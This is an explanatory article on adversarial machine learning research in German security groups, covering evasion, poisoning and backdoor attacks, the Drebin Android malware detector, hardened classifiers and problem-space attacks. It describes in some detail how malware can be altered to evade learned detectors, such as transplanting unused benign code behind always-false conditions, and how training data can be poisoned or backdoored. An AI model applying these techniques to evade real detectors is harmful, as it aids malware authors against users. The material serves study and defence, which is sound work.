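# Adversarial machine learning in computer security research at Braunschweig, Berlin and Bochum

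## How learned security systems work and how they are attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Its early cases came from security. In 2004, researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a learned filter while leaving it readable, according to *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's survey of the field's first decade. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when researchers found that image-recognition networks could fail on pictures with changes too small for a person to see. Computer security groups in Braunschweig, Berlin and Bochum study such failures in malware detectors, source-code analysis, image and speech processing, and the software and hardware these systems run on.

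The field's vocabulary varies between communities, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy meant to unify it. In the 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

### From a file to a decision

A detector that looks for malicious apps on a phone, for example, receives an object x, the app's file. Learning algorithms mostly work on lists of numbers, so the system first measures properties of the file, such as the permissions the app requests or how often its code calls a certain function. This conversion is the feature map, written φ, and its result φ(x) is the app's feature vector. The model then turns the vector into a score g(φ(x)), a number that is higher for more suspicious apps. If the score reaches a threshold t, the system classifies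 the app as malicious, otherwise as harmless. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights inside g until the scores of known malicious and known harmless apps fall on different sides of the threshold. In deep learning, the model also computes features of its own before it produces the score.

A toy detector with two features makes this concrete. Let v₁ be the number of places in the code where an app sends a text message, and v₂ the number of places where it draws an ordinary menu. Suppose that training has produced the score

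g = 3v₁ − 4v₂ − 3

with a threshold of 0. An app with four message calls and one menu has the feature vector (4, 1) and the score 12 − 4 − 3 = 5, so the detector flags it. An app with one message call and three menus scores −12 and passes.

Two rates describe how well a detector performs. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malicious objects that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags by mistake. If a test set holds 200 malicious and 10,000 harmless apps, and the detector flags 180 of the malicious apps and 100 of the harmless ones, its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%. At that rate, an app store that checks a million harmless apps would have to deal with 10,000 false alarms. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more malware through (at a threshold of 6, the app with four message calls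 would pass). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. Neither rate accounts for how rare malware is among real inputs, and overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

Both rates also depend on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the test set, which security researchers cannot take for granted. Biggio, Corona and colleagues pointed out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, with a method dating from 2013) that spammers and malware authors change their samples to escape detection. A detection rate of 90% on last year's malware is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector will catch malware whose author has studied it.

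### The smallest change that alters the decision

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The search for one is an optimisation problem. Write δ for the list of changes to the feature vector and ‖δ‖ for the size of the change, measured here as ordinary straight-line distance. The attacker of a malware detector then wants to

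minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g(φ(x) + δ) < t.

For the toy detector, the answer follows from the gradient, which points in the direction in which a function rises fastest. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, here (3, −4). This vector has length 5, so a step of one unit directly against it lowers the score by 5. The flagged app at (4, 1) has a score of exactly 5, so the one-unit step δ = (−0.6, 0.8) moves it to (3.4, 1.8), where the score is 10.2 − 7.2 − 3 = 0. Any further step in that direction changes the label from "malicious" to "harmless". One-unit steps in other directions lower the score less. Adding one menu lowers it only to 1, and removing one message call lowers it only to 2.

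Real models have far more features, and their scores are rarely linear, so attackers approach the solution in small steps. Biggio and colleagues compute the gradient at the current point, step against it, move the point back if it is too far from the original, and repeat until the score stops falling. They look for the lowest score within a fixed maximum distance, rather than the smallest change that crosses the threshold, because an example that only just crosses fails if the defender adjusts the threshold slightly. With a maximum distance of two units, the toy app could reach (2.8, 2.6) and a score of −5.

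The steps can lead into regions where the training data held no examples, and the score means little there. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that draws the search towards known harmless samples, although the attack then needs more changes. They tried the attack on detectors for malicious PDF documents. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear model.

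### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The attack on the toy detector is an evasion attack, which changes the input but not the trained model. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the resulting model makes errors. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early example against spam filters. The attackers added to the training set spam emails that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages, which left it of little use.

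Gaining control over training data can take little effort in malware detection, because anyone may submit files to the platforms where security companies exchange samples. Antivirus signatures or other outside methods then label the files, so the attacker chooses the training examples but not their labels. NIST's taxonomy calls this clean-label poisoning.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first such attack, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. An attacker who plants a backdoor this way must alter both the training data and, later, the input that carries the trigger. Whoever supplies the training code or the finished model can also insert a backdoor.

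### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that a detector is secure, or that an attack defeats it, means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's aims into three kinds of violation. An integrity violation gets something past a system that otherwise works normally, an availability violation makes the system useless to its legitimate users, and a privacy violation extracts confidential information from it. In one possible threat model for the phone detector, the attacker wants one particular malicious app to pass, can submit a hundred test apps and see the verdicts, and can add code to the app but not remove any.

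Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, including, in the strictest version, the training data and every weight. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it because the worst case sets an upper limit on the damage to expect. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing an input slightly and watching how the score changes. If the outputs are only decisions, the attacker can still search along the boundary between the two decisions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, attack it with full knowledge, and try the resulting examples on the real target. Such examples often transfer from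 one model to another. Many gray-box cases lie between these extremes, such as an attacker who knows the features but not the weights.

Even in a black-box attack, as Biggio and Roli point out, the attacker has to know at least what kind of property the system measures. Padding a program with code that never runs, for example, does not help against a detector that watches what the program does while running.

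A defence that stops a fixed attacker may fail against an adaptive one. A fixed attacker keeps using a known attack, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Suppose the defender of the toy detector starts to delete unused menus before counting. This catches an attacker who padded the app with dead menu code, but an adaptive attacker can evade the defence by making the app display the added menus for a moment.

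Spam followed this course for years. Filters learned suspicious words, so spammers misspelled them. From 2005 spammers put the message into an image, and when filters began to extract the text, they obscured it with noise. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes a similar pattern in research, where defences did well against weak attackers and failed against stronger ones. In one study, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each. Training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels has resisted attacks better, as have methods that prove a decision will not change within a certain distance of the input. Both kinds of defence reduce accuracy or need more computing time, and Vassilev and colleagues still list a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem.

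### Problem space and feature space

The best solution for the toy detector was the point (3.4, 1.8), but an app can only contain whole numbers of message calls and menus. The nearest useful whole-number point is (3, 2), with a score of −2. Reaching it requires removing a message call, which may be the one that makes money for the attacker. If the attacker can only add features, the smallest change that evades the detector is two extra menus, which gives (4, 3) and a score of −3. This change is twice as large as the theoretical minimum.

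The example mixes two different spaces. The feature space contains the vectors of numbers into which a system converts its inputs. The problem space contains the real objects, such as apps, programs or recordings, that an attacker must produce. In image recognition, the gap between them is small because the input numbers are the pixel values. An attacker who has computed new values therefore has a new picture, apart from rounding. Even when a network computes its own features, the attacker can trace the gradient back through the network to the pixels.

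With software, an attacker cannot simply work back from a desired feature vector to a program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally describes this obstacle, known as the inverse feature-mapping problem. The feature map φ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so there is no procedure for turning the vector into a program and no gradient to follow back to the code. Some vectors correspond to no possible program. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) adds that going from program to features is also difficult, because a single edit can change many features at once by amounts the attacker cannot easily control.

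Pierazzi and colleagues call the unwanted shifts side-effect features. Suppose the attacker of the toy detector copies two menus from a harmless app, and the copied code contains a message call. The vector is now (5, 3) instead of (4, 3), and the score is 0, so the detector still flags the app. Copying a third menu without another message call lowers the score to −4. The attack then succeeds with a change much larger than the minimum, but the size of the change doesn't matter to the attacker as long as the app works. Distance in feature space is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to attack software.

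Other conditions take its place, and Pierazzi and colleagues ask every designer of a problem-space attack to specify four. The first is which transformations the attacker can use, for example only adding code. The second is that the altered object must keep its meaning, so malware must still do its damage. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers test them on sample inputs or use only edits that cannot change a program's behavior. The third is that the object must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The fourth is that the change must survive ordinary preprocessing, such as removing dead code from a program or compressing an image.

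An attack that only changes the feature vector does not by itself meet these requirements. It reveals a weakness in the model, but the program it describes may not run, as *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), a paper on evading Android malware detectors, warns. It is less clear how much this gap between feature vectors and working programs protects detectors in practice. In preliminary experiments for *PAD* (2023), a paper on hardening such detectors, side-effect features did not notably weaken the attacks for one refined set of Android features. Attackers can also work with real programs from the start, applying permissible edits one at a time and keeping those that lower the detector's score. They can do this with or without a gradient to guide the choice of the next edit.

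### The frequency domain

Images and sound recordings are signals, and it is often more useful to describe them by their frequencies than by a list of pixels or samples. *Adversarial Preprocessing*, a paper on image scaling by Quiring, Klein and colleagues, explains that any signal is a sum of regular waves of different frequencies. For example, over one second, the signal s(t) = 3 sin(2π·2t) + 0.5 sin(2π·40t) is a large wave that rises and falls twice, with a ripple of 40 small waves on top. In the frequency domain, it has only two components, one of strength 3 at 2 cycles per second and one of strength 0.5 at 40 cycles per second. In an image, position takes the place of time, so a smooth sky consists mainly of low frequencies, while sharp edges and fine texture add high ones. An attacker can change frequencies that people barely notice but a computer still processes, and a defender can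 search the frequency domain for traces that the eye or ear would miss. The highest frequency also determines how densely a system has to sample a signal. The ripple needs at least 80 samples per second, and with fewer, a fast wave can look like a slow one, an effect called aliasing.

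## The research groups and institutes in Braunschweig, Berlin and Bochum

Konrad Rieck and Thorsten Holz are the central figures in this research. Rieck's group moved from Göttingen to Braunschweig and then to Berlin, while Holz built up a systems security group in Bochum. Their students and co-authors have moved several times since. The Cluster of Excellence CASA, a large research programme in Bochum, has also supported projects in Braunschweig and Berlin.

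### Early work in Berlin

According to CASA, Rieck took his doctorate at TU Berlin and worked at Fraunhofer FIRST, a research institute in the same city. In 2006 and 2007, he and Pavel Laskov published work on anomaly detection for network traffic. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual, so it can catch previously unrecorded attacks. Because normal traffic changes with the time of day and the programs in use, the detector has to keep learning from new traffic. Anyone can send such traffic, so an attacker can poison the detector's training without access to the stored training data.

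Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far such an attacker can get. Marius Kloft was then in Berkeley with a second post in TU Berlin's machine learning group, Laskov was in Tübingen, and the traffic for their experiments came from Fraunhofer FIRST. The detector they studied is very simple. It converts each request into a vector, computes the mean c of the n vectors in its training window, and flags a new vector x if

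‖x − c‖ > r.

The detector treats everything within radius r of the centre as normal. The attacker wants it to accept a malicious request A that lies outside this ball. In this white-box threat model, the attacker knows the algorithm and the training data, since anyone who intercepts traffic to the server sees roughly what the detector learns from.

Kloft and Laskov proved that the best next step is to send a point on the line from the centre towards A, exactly at the edge of the ball. The detector still accepts it, the centre shifts slightly towards A, and the ball moves along. Let D be the distance that the centre has moved towards A, measured in radii. If the detector keeps every point it has ever accepted, each new one counts for less, and i attack points achieve at most

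D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Nelson and Joseph had found in 2006 that the number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the distance the centre must move, which favours defenders. But a detector with unlimited memory cannot follow legitimate changes in traffic. If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of n points, and each new point displaces the equivalent of one old point, i attack points can move the centre by D = i/n radii. Suppose n is 1,000 and the attacker's target A lies three radii from the centre, so that the centre must move by two. The detector with unlimited memory requires at least 1,000·(e² − 1), or about 6,400, attack points, while the one with a fixed window requires 2,000. Kloft and Laskov also tried to preserve variety in the window by discarding the old point most similar to the new one. In simulations the attack still progressed at a steady rate, and in high-dimensional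 data it progressed faster than under the simpler rule.

These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Suppose instead that a fraction ν of it comes from the attacker. Each attack point pushes the centre forward by r/n, while each honest point pulls it back on average by D·r/n. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift can never exceed

D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls a share ν = 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by only about 5% of the radius on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by two radii would require two thirds of the traffic. This calculation assumes that the detector still accepts all honest requests after the ball has moved. Kloft and Laskov also analysed the case without that assumption, adding a second safeguard: the system returns to a safe state and stops learning if its false-positive rate exceeds a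 limit α. The bound becomes (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)), which is 5.4% of the radius for ν = 5% and α = 0.1%.

For the experiments they used 2,950 real web requests and 69 attacks from 20 classes, which they generated with the penetration-testing toolkit Metasploit. They also had to turn a vector back into a working request. To do this, they assembled the attack data from pieces of real requests and proposed placing it in the body of a request type that needs no body, since a server should ignore data there. Against a detector trained on 250 requests, an attacker in full control had to overwrite at most 35% of the training points before the detector accepted the malicious request. The real exploits thus needed far less poisoning than the example with three radii. Protection depends on keeping the attacker's share of the traffic small, which is easier on a busy server.

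### Göttingen, Braunschweig and the return to Berlin

Rieck moved to the University of Göttingen and then to TU Braunschweig, where he headed the Institute of System Security. TU Berlin's *Research Projects* lists projects begun between 2011 and 2015 under Göttingen and others begun between 2015 and 2019 under Braunschweig. In Göttingen the group mostly looked for better ways to find attacks and software flaws, often using machine learning. In Braunschweig it also began to study learning systems as targets of attack. The project TWINS (2018–2022) compared attacks on machine learning with attacks on digital watermarks, and ELSA (2019–2022) examined methods that explain the decisions of deep learning in security.

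On 1 January 2023 Rieck became head of a new group for machine learning and security at TU Berlin and at BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data. In BIFOLD's *Welcome Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck* (2023), he said he chose Berlin because the environment there was gradually bringing together all key areas of AI. BIFOLD had already called him a fellow in its news on his group's 2020 image-scaling paper. He is now BIFOLD's deputy director, according to his page, *Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck*. The group's address in Franklinstraße is the one Kloft gave for TU Berlin's machine learning group in 2010.

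The group is small compared with the Bochum institutions but still growing. It took on four doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher between March 2025 and August 2026, according to TU Berlin's *News and Updates*, and BIFOLD's graduate school advertised ten doctoral positions in January 2025. Almost all of the group's work concerns machine learning. The older project list places six projects in Berlin, and all but one have a learning or AI component in their descriptions. The exception is PACO, which studies security flaws that arise when two programs read the same file differently.

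### The institutions in Bochum

Security research in Bochum began with cryptography and hardware. Ruhr University Bochum started Germany's first degree course in IT security in 2000 with 30 students. A year later it set up two chairs, one for the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin and one for Christof Paar, who works on the security of embedded devices. In 2002 it founded the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security with a donation from the entrepreneur Horst Görtz's foundation. The institute is a research department of the university and brings together computer scientists, engineers, mathematicians, and scholars from the humanities and social sciences. According to its *About Us* page, it has around 160 scientists, including 36 professors.

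CASA, a cluster of excellence, is based at this institute. Clusters of excellence are large, fixed-term research programmes that Germany's federal and state governments fund through the German Research Foundation (DFG). CASA's first phase, "Cyber Security in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries", ran from 2019 to 2025. In May 2025 the DFG approved a second phase, "Securing the Digital Society", with about €53 million for 2026 to 2032 (CASA, 2026), or roughly €7.6 million a year.

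CASA's *Excellence Strategy* describes six research hubs, whose subjects range from quantum-resistant cryptography and trustworthy software to the human and societal side of security. The partners are the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, TU Berlin and the universities of Bonn and Duisburg-Essen. Defence against AI-based disinformation is one of the new priorities, along with quantum technologies and ransomware.

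Machine learning is a minority interest in the cluster. CASA lists 41 principal investigators, the senior researchers responsible for its programme, and gives a main focus for 39 of them. Eight list machine learning, AI or language models, and twelve list cryptography. The eight include Rieck, the only principal investigator from TU Berlin, and Ghassan Karame, a CASA hub leader who also works on blockchains and storage. The count is only a rough guide to the proportion, because such short descriptions can miss people who use learning methods without naming them.

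The third institution in Bochum is the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP), part of the Max Planck Society, a German organisation for basic research. The institute gives May 2019 as its founding date, but the society's *Sicherheit und Privatsphäre im digitalen Raum schützen* (2026) counts from 2018, when there were two directors, Gilles Barthe and Paar. The society filled the last of the institute's six departments in 2025. Barthe's department works on the principles of security and privacy, Paar's on embedded security, Peter Schwabe's on cryptographic engineering, Holz's on system security, Meeyoung Cha's on data science and online misinformation, and Carmela Troncoso's on privacy engineering. CASA's principal investigators include all six directors and nine other MPI-SP researchers. Of the directors, only Cha and Holz mention machine learning or language models in their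 CASA entries.

### Researchers who moved between the sites

Holz worked at Ruhr University Bochum from 2010 to 2021 and was co-spokesperson of CASA in its first years, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dr. Thorsten Holz*. He then moved to the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken before returning to Bochum as a director at MPI-SP. He still collaborates with Rieck, and BIFOLD's *Micha Horlboge* lists a May 2026 paper on securing AI agents that he and Rieck wrote with members of the Berlin group.

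Two younger researchers moved between the groups in opposite directions. Erwin Quiring, first author of the image-scaling and source-code papers from Braunschweig, received his doctorate there in 2021, according to the online bibliography *Erwin Quiring*, and moved to Bochum. There he and Asja Fischer supervised a doctoral student's work on forging watermarks in generated images, which Ruhr University Bochum announced as a conference paper for 2025. Thorsten Eisenhofer received his doctorate in Bochum as part of CASA and joined Rieck in Berlin as a postdoctoral researcher in September 2023. He is now tenure-track faculty at CISPA, which introduced him as a new member in March 2026. Before Eisenhofer's move, he and Quiring had worked with Holz and Rieck on attacks against systems that automatically assign scientific papers to reviewers.

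Fischer came to security from machine learning, whereas Holz and Rieck both started in computer security. Since 2019 she has led a chair for machine learning in Bochum that mainly studies the theory of deep learning. Its second area is the overlap between machine learning and security, including robustness against adversarial attacks and defences against generated media, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Chair for Machine Learning*.

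Other former members of Rieck's group now work elsewhere. TU Berlin's *Research Team* lists Daniel Arp as a professor at TU Wien and Christian Wressnegger as a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Arp, known for the Android malware detector Drebin, had rejoined the group in Berlin in November 2023 after a period at University College London. Alexander Warnecke, who completed a thesis on explainable machine learning in 2024, went to the software company Databricks. Collaboration with Braunschweig also continued after Rieck left. In 2024 the Berlin group and colleagues at TU Braunschweig won an award at the USENIX Security Symposium for joint work on attacks against websites.

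### Joint projects and publication lists

The sites are also connected through funding. ELSA was a CASA project, although the work took place in Braunschweig. PACO, TELLY and DISTEL, which the group lists under Berlin, also belong to the cluster. TELLY (2023–2026) tests the limits of machine learning in finding software vulnerabilities. DISTEL (2026–2029) compares how large language models behave across model variants, software and hardware, to find differences that affect security.

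The Berlin group also has projects with funders outside the cluster, including MALFOY and AMIRA. The European Research Council supports MALFOY with a grant to Rieck. The project studies how attackers could use learning algorithms and how to stop them. It began in 2023, and TU Berlin's *Machine Learning and Security* now lists 2027 as its final year, while the older project list gave 2028. AMIRA will run from 2027 to 2030 with BIFOLD funding and partners at KIT and Imperial College London. It will study mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's decisions to particular circuits inside it, and how an attacker could plant false circuits to produce false explanations. The group was still advertising a doctoral position for AMIRA in November 2026.

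Because of these ties, the institutions' publication lists do not reliably show where the research was done. CASA's page *Konrad Rieck* lists the Braunschweig papers on image scaling and on disguising the authorship of source code, as well as the catalogue of pitfalls in security research. BIFOLD's page *Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck* also lists the catalogue, which involved six universities, and describes the work as led by BIFOLD researchers at TU Berlin. The Horst Görtz Institute's history includes Rieck's European grant under 2022, when he still worked in Braunschweig. He is an associated member of the institute, so the entry is legitimate, but adding up the output of Bochum, Berlin and Braunschweig from such lists would count some work two or three times.

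## Evading malware detectors: Drebin and its successors

Drebin is a detector for malicious Android apps that researchers have long used to test evasion attacks. Rieck's group, then in Göttingen, developed it with Michael Spreitzenbarth of Siemens in Munich. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues described it in the paper *Drebin*, published in February 2014. Android lets people install apps from outside Google's store, so the developers wanted a check that runs on the phone itself. Phones of the time weren't powerful enough to monitor every app while it ran, so Drebin uses static analysis, which examines an app's files without running them.

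### How Drebin scores an app

Drebin extracts four sets of features from each of two parts of an Android app, the manifest and the bytecode. The manifest is a file in which every app declares its components and the access it needs. The bytecode is the compiled program, which Drebin searches for text strings and API calls (calls to functions of the Android system).

| Source | Feature set | What it records |
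|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | Requested hardware, such as the camera or GPS |
| Manifest | Requested permissions | For example, permission to send text messages |
| Manifest | App components | Names of the app's screens and background services |
| Manifest | Filtered intents | System messages the app listens for, such as the notice that the phone has restarted |
| Bytecode | Restricted API calls | Calls for which Android demands a permission |
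| Bytecode | Used permissions | Permissions that the app both requests and uses |
| Bytecode | Suspicious API calls | For example, calls that read the device number or run external commands |
| Bytecode | Network addresses | IP addresses, host names and URLs |

Some of these features are more informative together. For example, an app that makes a restricted call without requesting the matching permission may be using an exploit to get around Android's controls.

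Each feature is a string of text, and the developers' data contained about 545,000 distinct strings. The feature vector φ(x) has one position per string, which is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 otherwise. Nearly all positions are 0, because an app of m bytes can contain at most m of the strings. The phone therefore only has to store the strings it finds in the app.

The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). During training, this algorithm looks for the flat boundary that separates malicious from harmless apps with the widest possible margin on both sides. The result is one weight w for every feature s. Since the vector contains only zeros and ones, the score is simply the sum of the weights of the features that the app contains:

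f(x) = Σ wₛ, summed over all features s in x.

A separate computer trains the model, and the phone downloads the finished version, which is about 280 kilobytes. In the developers' tests, checking an app took 10 seconds on average on mobile devices and less than a second on a desktop computer.

Drebin uses the same sum to explain its decisions. It inserts the features with the largest weights into prepared sentences, which tell the user, for example, that the app communicates with a certain host. For GoldDream, a malware family that spies on text messages and sends the data to a server, the two features with the largest weights were a call for sending text messages (1.07) and the name of that server (0.93). Neural networks have no such simple sum, so researchers later tested separate explanation methods on malware detectors.

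### Data and detection rates

Arp and colleagues collected 131,611 apps between August 2010 and October 2012. Of these, 96,150 came from Google's store, 19,545 from Chinese markets, 2,810 from Russian markets and the rest from malware forums, blogs and other sites. In such a mixture, an app's origin can be spuriously correlated with whether it is malicious. The researchers labeled the apps using ten antivirus scanners on the online service VirusTotal, counting an app as malicious if at least two scanners flagged it. Removing adware left 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps.

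Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on a random two thirds of the data, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this ten times. On average, it detected 94% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. Three earlier static methods detected between 10% and 50% at the same false-positive rate. The average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so a rate of 1% amounts to about 0.4 false alarms per phone, which they considered acceptable.

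Drebin also detected more malware than nine of the ten scanners. The best scanner detected 96%. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the scanners had false-positive rates of at most 0.3%, well below Drebin's, and the labels came from the scanners themselves. A malicious app that only one of the ten recognised entered the data as harmless.

Drebin had difficulty recognising new families of malware, which the researchers simulated by removing all samples of a family from the training data. Adding ten samples back raised the average detection rate by more than 25 percent, because many members of a family are slightly altered copies of one another.

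The developers released the malicious apps and all extracted features, which allowed other groups to repeat and extend the experiments. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the detector from its published description and reproduced the original results. *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, by Daoudi, Allix and colleagues in Luxembourg, examined how the detector works, beyond its detection scores. The linear model also makes attacks easier to study, because anyone who knows the weights can calculate exactly which changes lower the score most. An attack on a neural network may miss the best solution and make the network seem safer than it is. Arp and colleagues had themselves warned that attackers could lower the score by adding harmless features.

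### An example with five features

Suppose that a small version of Drebin has a threshold of 1 and these invented weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | +1.2 |
| Call that sends a text message | +0.9 |
| Address of a server used by earlier malware | +0.7 |
| Declared use of a touchscreen | −1.1 |
| Readiness to handle other apps' requests to send a message | −0.9 |

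A malicious app that secretly sends messages to expensive numbers contains the first three features. Its score is 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.8, so the detector flags it. The attacker then declares in the manifest that the app uses a touchscreen, which every phone has, and the score falls to 1.7. Adding the last feature lowers it to 0.8, and the app passes. The app still sends its messages because neither addition interferes with the malicious code.

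Removing features is riskier. Without the call that sends messages, the score falls only to 1.9, and the app can no longer earn money. Without the permission, Android blocks the call. The attacker would have to remove both to bring the score below the threshold, to 0.7, and the app would then be harmless. The server address is easier to hide because the app can store it encrypted and decrypt it while running. That lowers the score to 2.1, but the decryption may require new calls that look suspicious. Android also checks the integrity of running apps and closes an app if, for example, a careless edit leaves a call with the wrong type of input.

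### Spreading the weight over more features

Two additions were enough in the example because single features had large weights. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues proposed limiting these weights during training. Arp and Rieck worked in Braunschweig, and the other seven authors at the University of Cagliari in Italy.

Their argument starts from the amount by which an attacker can lower the score per changed feature. Sort the weights by absolute size and call the largest |w₍₁₎|, the next |w₍₂₎|, and so on. An attacker who changes K features can achieve an average drop per feature of at most

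(|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|)/K ≤ |w₍₁₎|.

A single change can therefore move the score by no more than the size of the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues kept the training objective of the ordinary SVM but bounded each weight from below and above, and called the result Sec-SVM. In the five-feature example, the attacker had to lower the score by 1.8. If no weight exceeded 0.2 in size, the same reduction would take at least nine changes. However, a model with such small weights has to use many more features to reach the same margin, which makes it larger and harder to summarise.

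For the experiments, Demontis and colleagues used a version of the Drebin data with 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. They drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half of them, and reserved the other half for simulated attackers without access to the real training data. They used the remaining apps as the test set. They kept the 10,000 features that best distinguished the two classes and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

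The white-box attacker in these tests goes through the features from the largest weight to the smallest and adds any absent feature with a negative weight. In a second variant, the attacker also removes features with positive weights, but only from the bytecode, since removing permissions and other manifest entries would damage the app. For a linear model, this procedure finds the best possible attack for any number of changes.

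At a false-positive rate of 1%, the original classifier's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level only after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues described this as roughly a tenfold improvement, although the figures give a factor of 7.5. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the best classifier in the comparison, which found more than 96%.

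They also disguised malware with DexGuard, a commercial tool that protects legitimate apps against copying and analysis. Detection never fell below 90%, even at the strongest setting, which encrypted most of the app's classes. DexGuard left the manifest largely intact and did not target the features with the greatest weight. A few changes chosen with knowledge of the model lowered detection far more than DexGuard's extensive changes did.

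Bounded weights cannot help once malware has the same features as harmless apps. In another attack, the attacker did not know the model and added the features most common in harmless apps. This required more changes, but eventually the two kinds of app had almost identical feature vectors. No learning algorithm can separate identical vectors, so a defence against this attack needs features that are harder to imitate.

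### Transplanting code from harmless apps

Demontis and colleagues counted changes to the feature vector and expected an attacker to struggle to make many of them in a real app. Pierazzi and colleagues, who all worked at British institutions, tested this in the problem space, that is, on the apps themselves. Their attacker, again with full knowledge of the model, transplants pieces of code from harmless apps into malware.

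In preparation, the attack selects the 500 features that count most strongly as harmless and collects up to five pieces of code for each. Each piece must include everything it needs to work. If the feature is a particular screen, for example, the piece contains the command that opens the screen, the screen's code and the statements that prepare the command's inputs. The attack then inserts each piece into a nearly empty app to measure its side-effect features, and discards any piece whose overall effect would raise the score. For a given malicious app, it ranks the remaining pieces by how much they lower the score, selects from the top until the app should pass, and then inserts all the selected pieces.

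The design follows the four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues had set for problem-space attacks:

- **Available changes:** the attack only adds code and never removes any.
- **Preserved behaviour:** a condition that is always false guards each added piece, so the new code never runs.
- **Plausibility:** the pieces come from real apps. Each may add at most one permission, and none that Android classifies as dangerous.
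- **Resistance to preprocessing:** the attack words the guarding condition so that an analysis tool cannot easily work out that it is always false and delete the code behind it.

The experiment used 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, with 66% used for training. Before any attack, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 (90%) of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, while the hardened Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). The comparison is rough because the two classifiers may have had different false-positive rates.

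The attack then found an evasive version of every detected app on which the transplantation software worked, for both classifiers. Pierazzi and colleagues left out the apps on which it failed, so the 100% success rate does not apply to all malware in the test. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. The altered apps could still be installed and started on a simulated phone, but this basic check did not cover every function.

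Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but this made little difference in the finished apps because a single piece of code can bring in many features at once. Most of the altered apps also stayed within the normal range of harmless apps in size and similar properties. The fifteen changes that Demontis and colleagues had measured therefore overstate how much work the defence creates for a real attacker.

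Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that an attack on real apps can succeed only if a successful attack on the feature vector exists within the limits of what the attacker can change. A defender who can rule out such feature-vector attacks can therefore rule out attacks on real apps too, provided the limits are accurate and allow for transplanted code.

### Malware that changes over time

Pierazzi and colleagues deliberately split their apps at random rather than by age. If they had trained on older apps and attacked newer ones, they could not have told whether an app escaped detection because of the attack or because malware had changed in the meantime. Such changes in the data, called concept drift, lower detection rates even without an attack.

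A random split hides this effect, because it puts apps from the future into the training data. Malware comes in families, so a detector that has seen one member of a new family during training easily recognises the others in the test. In real use, it would not have seen any. Pendlebury and colleagues, who worked in London and at the Bundeswehr University Munich, set three rules for realistic tests:

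1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same time. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise old and new versions of Android's functions.
3. The share of malware in the test set must match its share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android on the basis of estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

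The third rule matters because of the measure that many papers report. The F₁ score combines the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious:

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R).

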